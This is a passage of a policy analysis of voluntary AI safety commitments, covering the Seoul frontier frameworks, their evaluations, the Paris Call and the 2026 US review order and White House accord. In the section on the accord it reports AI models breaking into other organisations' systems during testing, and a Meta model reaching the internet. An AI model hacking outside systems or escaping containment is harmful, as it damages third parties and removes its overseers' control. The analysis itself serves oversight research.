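Most of the detail concerns managing risk. A company agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, test whether a model is close to them, and explain how it will keep the risk below them. If it cannot keep the risk below them, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This goes well beyond the White House commitments, which left open what a company should do after a bad test result. But each company sets its own thresholds and can withhold commercially sensitive information. It can also change its approach, as long as it publishes its reasons.

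The frameworks turn these general promises into rules for particular dangers. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic has to strengthen the model's protection against theft and misuse.

### Who published, and when

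METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed safety policies before the commitments. Google DeepMind published its policy only four days before the announcement, so it may have been an early response to the call.

The table lists every signatory that had published a framework by the end of 2025. The last three columns come from the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and cover the measures most directly requested in the Seoul text.

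| Company | First published | Sets capability thresholds | Says when it would halt deployment | Says when it would halt development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Summer 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
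| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | No | No | Yes |

Eight signatories missed the date. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows no framework from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a full policy. xAI was also late on a strict reading, since it did not replace its draft until August 2025.

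Inflection had the partial excuse of having lost most of its staff to Microsoft, but Mistral, whose home country hosted the summit, had no such excuse.

The clustering of new frameworks in February 2025 is the best evidence that the call had an effect. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. The companies had promised these documents nearly nine months earlier, and they probably would not have finished them in the same month unless the date mattered to them.

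These companies might eventually have published a framework without the call. The EU's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of advanced models in August 2025, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. For Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the call may therefore have brought publication forward by only six to eleven months. But those laws also drew on the frameworks, and legislators might have passed weaker laws, or passed them later, if companies had not already shown that such documents were feasible.

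### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Only six of the 12 frameworks have all three elements in the table, and three of those six belong to companies that had a policy before the announcement. The call therefore produced three frameworks, from Meta, G42 and Microsoft, that cover the main points of the Seoul text. Cohere's framework is the furthest from that text. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real problems for a company selling AI to businesses but mostly not the severe risks the signatories had promised to address.

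The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, judged the companies more harshly in a February 2025 report. It found that most of the 16 companies had broken at least one part of the promise, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). It named Meta among them, even though Meta had published in time. Because missing one part counted as falling short, the finding is more consistent with METR's table than it may seem.

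*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded all 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low not only because the standard is demanding, since a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. AI companies can still reasonably reply that aviation had decades to develop its methods.

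Companies scored among their lowest on one of the clearest Seoul commitments, that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also avoided firm commitments on important decisions, saying for example that they "may consider" pausing development, a promise they could keep without ever pausing.

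### Companies that never signed

By December 2025, nine of the 17 signatories that had no framework before the call had published one. METR knew of no non-signatory that had published one by then. Selection may explain much of this difference, because companies already planning a framework had more reason to sign.

A better comparison uses companies at a similar level. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave nine developers an overall safety score out of 4.3.

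| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Before the call | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Before the call | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Before the call | 2.01 |
| Meta | Signed | After the call | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Signed | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | None | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed | After the call | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None | 0.47 |
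| Mistral | Signed | None | 0.33 |

The three highest-scoring companies are the ones that had a framework before the announcement, which looks like a selection effect. Z.ai and Alibaba are the most informative pair, since both are Chinese developers without a published framework and only Z.ai signed. Their scores are almost identical. The index's reviewers think both scores mostly reflect Chinese regulation.

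Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but scored lower than DeepSeek, which did not sign. Among these nine companies, signing without having a framework was not associated with a higher score. The scores are slightly biased in the signatories' favour, because taking part in the Seoul commitments is one of the index's indicators.

Meta and xAI, which published their frameworks only after the call, average about 1.0, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 for the signatories without a framework and for the non-signatories. The gap is small, and with two companies in each group, it could easily be unrelated to the frameworks.

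### Whether publication changed conduct

A framework matters only if it changes what a company does, and Anthropic offers one of the clearest examples. In May 2025 it added stronger security and misuse safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's threshold for help with weapons. This shows that a framework can affect a release. But Anthropic's framework was eight months older than the Seoul call, so the example is weak evidence about companies that wrote theirs because governments asked.

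xAI is a less encouraging case. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited it with numerical thresholds but found no explanation of how crossing one would lead to safeguards. Seven months later the reviewers still found no procedure linking the thresholds to decisions about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's overall position had dropped from fourth to seventh. It had also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, which it published about six weeks later.

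Google was also late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, short account of the model's safety about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this. The accusation is hard to prove because the companies had promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments but had set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Even so, a safety report is much less useful if it comes out after millions of people have started using the model.

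The December 2025 index found, however, that more companies were testing for severe risks, and that xAI and Z.ai had disclosed more about how they tested. Z.ai did this without a framework, so it is again difficult to credit the call. The reviewers also thought that the tests covered too few risks and that the outside reviews were far from independent.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

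Companies have since revised many of the documents, sometimes to expand their commitments. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and the use of models inside the company. Meta added provisions on losing control of a model.

The promise to stop, however, has weakened. OpenAI's April 2025 policy revision allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in the third version of its policy. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made them depend on what competitors did.

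There is a reasonable argument for such an exception. If a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the public may still get the dangerous model, from the company that takes fewer precautions. In the assurance game, the worst outcome for a company is to keep its promise alone, and an exception for competitors protects it from that. But the exception also allows one developer's conduct to release several others from their promises, and with companies like xAI and DeepSeek in the market, the condition does not seem hard to meet. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

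The Seoul text contains no exception for competitors. It lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so weakening a framework is not automatically a breach, but doing so without an explanation is closer to one. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. They also found that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat, because companies did not always publish a record of their changes.

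The law now limits how far companies can retreat from their commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. Published promises therefore have a legal force that they lacked in 2024. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, just as the law on deceptive claims gives them a reason to use vague wording.

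The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but tied to a binding law. The AI Act imposes duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risks", and they can show compliance by signing the code and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The criteria are stricter than Seoul's, because a company's risk levels must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that declines must still obey the Act and show compliance another way, so it cannot free-ride as easily as it could on the Seoul commitments.

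### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. Six countries signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

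The list of endorsers has since changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes it as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy that the Dutch government published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI without explanation. South Korea, which announced the Seoul commitments with Britain, is on neither list.

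Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second qualification allows a company to keep the promise without changing what it already does. Such wording, which reflects the signatories' preference for the status quo, is unusual in a government call.

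In the most concrete new promise, developers commit to mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down any model within their control, including while they are training it or using it internally. The Seoul text has nothing as specific. But the declaration does not set out when a company would have to use these mechanisms.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the announcement | 16 | 10 |
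| Deadline | Framework by February 2025 | None |
| Limits on risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold | A means of shutting models down, with no stated trigger |
| Outside testing | Companies consider the results "as appropriate" | Companies support it "where appropriate" |
| Sharing information | "Work toward" it | Alerts and reports on serious incidents, in a form still to be agreed |
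| What governments promise | Nothing | Confidential channels for whistleblowers |

The Paris declaration's wording on outside testing drew criticism, though Seoul's was no firmer. Paris is weaker mainly because it has no date and no thresholds, which METR and others used to check who had kept the Seoul promise. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Its supporters can point to the plan for a common way of publishing test results, which would make companies easier to compare than their 12 differently designed frameworks do. The signatories also agreed to create a public repository for such material. But neither plan has a deadline, and the agreement on incident reports is partly to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

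Turnout was also weaker, by more than a comparison of the totals shows. Only five of the 16 original Seoul signatories joined: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several of the newcomers do not compete to build the most advanced general-purpose models, so a promise to be able to shut down a frontier model requires very little of them. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes video software, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models.

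The demands of the text can hardly explain why Google and Meta stayed away, since they are weaker than what both companies promised in Seoul. Google also signed the EU's code, which is stricter than either declaration. Domestic politics may be a better explanation. The American government had not endorsed the Paris text, and in September it had obtained its own accord from AI executives, which Euronews described as an agreement to "self-police" (*AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). A company that had just made promises in Washington had less to gain from making others in Paris. However, nobody has published a list of the companies Macron invited, so some of the absentees may never have been asked.

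It is too early to look for changes in conduct. A later evaluator will need to know which signatories already admitted independent testers on 9 November 2026, and which could already shut down a model during training. The promise on testing refers to "existing practices", so without this information a company that changed nothing could look the same as one that kept its promise.

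## The US model review and AI accord of 2026

The Trump administration, which did not endorse the Paris Call, made two requests to AI developers in 2026. In June the president invited them to let the government examine their most capable models before release, and officials decided not to publish the terms. In September six companies promised at a White House lunch to let outside auditors check their safety controls, under an accord that Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted.

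### An order postponed, then shortened

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on model review on 21 May, and had invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar", had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing system. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken with Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the order might hinder America's lead over China.

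Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, without a livestream or public ceremony (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The main change was a shorter review. The May draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

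The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design the review with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer would help the government choose these partners. The order ruled out any compulsory licence or permit.

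The 30 days therefore end at the first release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have the model to themselves.

A shorter review is cheaper for companies and more manageable for the government. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If every release at that pace were reviewed, officials would have about six models to examine at any one time with a 90-day review, two with a 30-day review, and about one with a 14-day review.

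Five days after the cancelled ceremony, Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that the objection was to the government having any settled role. The signing suggests that they were too pessimistic, since Trump accepted such a role once the review was shorter. But the order mostly added coordination between agencies, since the Commerce Department had already signed agreements with leading developers earlier in the year to test their models before release.

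### A framework the public cannot read

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

The known details come from people familiar with the meeting. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, they would keep it in a high-security environment, where their own employees would have limited access to it. The limited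 access could hurt a developer more than the delay to its product, because developers use their unreleased models for their own research.

The June order was a public request, but the terms the companies agreed to in August are secret, so their agreement barely counts as a voluntary commitment. Customers and journalists cannot criticise a company for breaking terms they have never seen. Evaluators cannot turn the terms into yes-or-no questions, the way Wang and colleagues did with the 2023 commitments. The law on deceptive claims is also much harder to apply, since a company that tells the public nothing about its promise can hardly mislead anyone about it.

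Secrecy does less damage among the companies that attended the briefing. They heard the same information and saw who else was there, which gives them some of the common knowledge that an assurance game requires. But they still cannot see whether a rival hands over its next model. Companies that did not attend know even less, and they have no text to sign if they want to join.

Keeping part of the framework secret makes sense, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 organisations signed on 9 September, accepts that some portions may be withheld but asks for the release of the standards, requirements and structure. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center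 for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules. Secrecy therefore weakens one of the more useful effects of a voluntary scheme, which is to show legislators what companies can do.

Smaller developers worry that a bank or hospital may prefer a large company's government-reviewed model to one from a company that was never invited to take part. The letter warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Just Security makes a similar point about early access, which the order leaves to negotiation between officials and a few developers.

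The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and this could help or hurt their developers. Exclusion spares them the delay and may help them catch up. But some told Nolan that exclusion was worse than inclusion, because customers might treat government review as a mark of quality. So far this is a fear about what customers will do, and testing it would require sales figures from before and after August. The developers were also unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry the US government.

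### What "voluntary" meant after 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls against Anthropic over the hacking abilities of its latest models, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). Officials were reportedly thinking of modifying the action within days. Export controls normally govern what a company may supply to foreigners, and the government can impose them without a vote in Congress. OpenAI faced a similar abrupt move. In July, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, *Brad Smith*, 2026).

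The government had promised in the order that review would not become a licence, and legally it did not. But any company deciding in August whether to cooperate had seen what the government could do to a model it considered dangerous. If an export control action would cost a company 20 times as much as a review, cooperating is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of such an action by more than 5 percentage points, even if the company sees no merit in the review.

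An export control, unlike a general law, can be imposed on one company immediately, at the discretion of the same officials who are asking for that company's cooperation. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court treated that kind of direct power as a reason to suspect coercion, although the case was about speech, and under the June order officials ask only for access.

The administration may not have meant the June action as a warning. Its stated concern was cybersecurity, and leading developers had already been giving the government early access to their models. But the action makes the August agreement poor evidence of what a request alone can do, because nobody can tell which companies wanted their models tested and which were afraid to refuse.

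### Six signatures on one page

By September the industry had its own reasons to want a public promise. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The founders of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were in a similar position after the accidents of the 1980s.

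Trump hosted 31 guests for lunch at the White House on 29 September, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026). That evening he published the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses his administration's preferred name for AI. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Musk, whose xAI was by then part of SpaceX.

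*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that track a model's dangerous capabilities, check that it behaves as intended and stop it from launching cyberattacks. The second is a dedicated team in the company that manages these controls, and the third is an external auditor that checks that they work. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which reads the auditor's reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

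The design resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Each layer checks the one below it, so a failure should occur only if several people miss or ignore the same problem. This is a sensible response to the summer's incidents. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that on the day of the lunch, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who reported directly to the board might have made those concerns harder to ignore.

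The layers all depend on the controls at the bottom, though, and each company chooses its own. The accord originally had no timetable or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the accord's text leaves room for lawmakers to make its measures compulsory later. The article also reports that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. All six had signed the Seoul commitments and published a frontier safety framework, so the first layer in particular added little.

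Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed. Their reasons are unclear. They were probably not opposed to voluntary promises in general, because both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul text, and Microsoft joined the Paris Call six weeks later. Microsoft had just published a draft code of conduct that bars its own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It may have preferred its own rules to a competitor's, but that is a guess.

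### A request that a company wrote

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), published the day after the lunch, traced the accord to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at the dinner. He then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. The sources are anonymous, but three people confirmed the story to Semafor and five to Politico. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

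If this is right, the accord was a government call only in a loose sense. A company made the proposal, and the government adopted it, contributing only the occasion and the president's signature. German ministers used to play a similar role when they acknowledged targets that industry federations had announced.

It matters who writes the terms, because both sides may gain from a deal and the author can keep most of the gain. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the result depends partly on which side has the bargaining power. Suppose that a law would prevent 20 units of harm and cost a company 30, and that each further unit costs more to prevent than the last:

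cost = 0.075 × (units of harm prevented)²

Suppose also that a deal rules out the law. The company will accept any deal that costs it no more than the law would on average. The government will accept any deal that prevents at least as much harm as it could expect to prevent by waiting. Whoever writes the terms can therefore offer the other side the least it would accept.

| Chance of a law without a deal | Harm prevented if the government writes the terms | Harm prevented if the company writes them |
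|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.1 units | 10 units |
| 10% | 6.3 units | 2 units |

If a law has an even chance of passing, the public loses about 4 of the 14 units by letting the company write the terms. If the threat of a law is weak, the public loses more than two-thirds of a much smaller total. September 2026 looked more like the weak-threat case. On the day of the lunch, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. Johnson, who could have brought a bill to a vote, told reporters that consensus was "elusive".

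A company is also unlikely to draft a promise that it would struggle to keep. The text tends to describe what the company already does or plans to do, so an evaluator can learn very little from its signature. The selection effect is therefore likely to be larger than in a call that officials wrote, at least for Meta.

A less strict text may have brought more companies into the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and a company may know better than an official what its rivals will accept. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and the July 2026 AI Safety Index gave xAI one of its lowest scores. These are the companies most likely to free-ride on others' promises, and both signed the accord. If a stricter text had lost them, the remaining signatories might have had better promises but more to fear from competitors. Microsoft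 and Amazon still did not sign.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Sacks did not sign the accord, but his view matters because he advises the president. The accord has made a federal law less likely if the White House regards the problem as solved, but it may have made one more likely if the White House regards the accord as a first draft of a law.

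### Deadlines at the turn of the year

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump's task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates. The table draws on *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) and on the White House's wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

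| Layer | What each company will do | Date | Not settled by the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 | How demanding the plan must be |
| Internal controls | Have "minimum internal standards" in place | 31 January 2027 | Who decides what the minimum is |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a release |
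| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | When it must finish, and whether anyone outside sees its report |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What follows from a bad report |

The dates are an improvement, since the Seoul deadline seems to have focused companies' efforts. Outsiders can also check whether a company has named an auditor much more easily than they can judge whether its controls are "robust". But a company could meet every December deadline without anyone having examined a model, because hiring an auditor is only the first step in an audit.

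Independence will also be hard to judge. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so even the outside directors on a committee there depend on him for their seats. A company could also name a firm that already works for it as its auditor. Meta, for instance, was using a contractor called Irregular for security testing when an error in Irregular's set-up let one of Meta's models onto the internet.

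The effect of the auditor deadline is hard to judge from Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had announced outside evaluators before the task force set it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but cannot veto publication. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside evaluators. These arrangements came after the September accord, which may have hastened them, but METR was already testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in July.

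Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX therefore provide better evidence. If all four have auditors with proper access in January, and none did in September, the accord probably contributed. Microsoft and Amazon offer a rough comparison, since they are of similar size and attended the same lunch but did not sign. If they also hire auditors over those months, that would point either to another cause, such as the summer's hacking incidents or a coming law, or to the accord's influence on companies that did not sign it. With only six companies, the comparison could only suggest an answer.

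### The laws already on the books

The signatories also faced state laws. California's SB 53 was already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the first of the accord's deadlines. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

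The accord's most novel promise was to hire an auditor, but the Illinois law would have required the companies it covers to have one by 2028 anyway. For those companies, the accord may have brought the hiring forward by about a year. That would still be useful, because the models are improving quickly. Hiring an auditor voluntarily in 2026 may also help a company shape what auditors look for when the law applies.

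The federal government has tried to weaken this threat. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* explains that Trump signed an order in December 2025 on federal pre-emption, which means overriding state AI laws with national policy. But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and Congress has not agreed on a replacement. A bipartisan draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes rules on transparency and independent verification.

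Expectations about Congress were shifting as the companies signed. Three days after the lunch, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic majority. The Democrats won both houses in November, and the task force set its deadlines a month later. A stronger threat of legislation may have made the companies more willing to accept deadlines, as the theory predicts. However, the task force had begun work in October and might have set deadlines by December whoever had won.

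### Companies that ask to be held back

Throughout the year, some of the same companies asked the government to require more of them. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on the day Trump signed the June order, and Anthropic published its own eight days later. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI wanted the government to evaluate every frontier model before release, without the power to block its release, while Anthropic wanted a system like aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

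In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call.

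In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would measure progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies that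 want the same signal from government can evidently still disagree about what it should measure.

A company would ask for this because, as in an assurance game, it loses customers and staff to its rivals if it slows down alone. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no specific lab should be "making that decision unilaterally" (quoted in Just Security). Unlike an official's encouragement, a statute could also remove the antitrust risk of agreeing to hold products back.

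Companies can sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House lunch, and Altman said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. But holding back one product for a while hurts a company far less than falling behind for a year, so the example does not disprove the companies' claim that they need help with longer delays.

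Sacks, less charitably, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. He applied the same label to Amodei's November plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that rules a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford may keep out smaller rivals, and that a slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead when it begins.

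Some of the evidence supports Sacks. OpenAI's June proposal would have Congress adopt the core of the state laws and then override the states. Khan warns that state protections could disappear years before the federal system is ready, and that audits could impose a cost on any start-up trying to reach the frontier. That cost depends on where the threshold for audits is set and who pays for them. A threshold like New York's $500 million in revenue would spare most small developers.

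The charge of regulatory capture fits other parts of Amodei's proposal badly. He asked for a government power to block training, which would apply first to the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. A firm that only wanted to exclude competitors could have asked for something less risky to itself. Sacks also welcomed the September accord, although the regulated companies had written it, each would choose its own controls, and the government had attached no penalty. The accord fits the usual definition of regulatory capture at least as well as a law that Congress would have to debate in public.

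## What the cases share, where they differ and what wider reviews found

The table compares the four older cases with the three main calls to AI developers. It omits the Paris Call, which is less than a month old. The entries for threat and cost are rough judgements, and the last column estimates what the call itself achieved.

| Call | How exact | Target for | Who checks | Threat of a law | Cost to firms | Invited firms that signed | Best estimate of effect |
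|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US toxic emissions, 1991 | National percentages, but firms chose their own | Each firm | Anyone, using a compulsory register | Strong | Moderate | 17% | Modest, perhaps a fifth of the reported fall |
| European cars, 1998 | 140 g/km by 2008 | Whole association | European Commission | Moderate | High | All, through their associations | Small: 2.3 g a year, against 2.0 before |
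| British salt and sugar, 2006 and 2016 | A figure for each type of food | Each type of food | Government agencies | Weak, except for milk drinks | Moderate to high | No signing | Salt unclear, sugar a few per cent |
| British boards, 2011 | 25% women by 2015 | Each firm | Government-backed review | Moderate | Very low | No signing | 5 to 9 points of a 12.5-point rise |
| White House AI commitments, 2023 | Mostly vague | Each firm | No official body | Moderate | Low | Unknown (16 signed) | Unknown |
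| Seoul AI commitments, 2024 | A document by a set date | Each firm | Outside groups | Moderate | Low | Unknown (20 signed) | Up to nine new frameworks, some perhaps only months early |
| White House AI accord, 2026 | Vague, with dates added later | Each firm | Auditors the firms hire | Weak in Congress, stronger from states and officials | Low so far | Unknown (6 signed) | Too early to tell |

The cost of compliance best fits the differences in results between the cases. The call on boards was the cheapest to meet and has the largest measured effect, while carmakers and confectioners faced high costs and changed little, even though both had exact targets. An exact target makes it easy to see when firms have missed it, but it does not make compliance cheaper.

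Seven cases cannot show how much each feature matters, because several features occur together in each case. The call on boards, for example, cost firms little, but it also set a target for each firm and was easy to check. Only the carmakers had a purely collective target. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches* reports that Denmark and the Netherlands moved away from that design by turning industry-wide commitments into thresholds that each firm had to meet.

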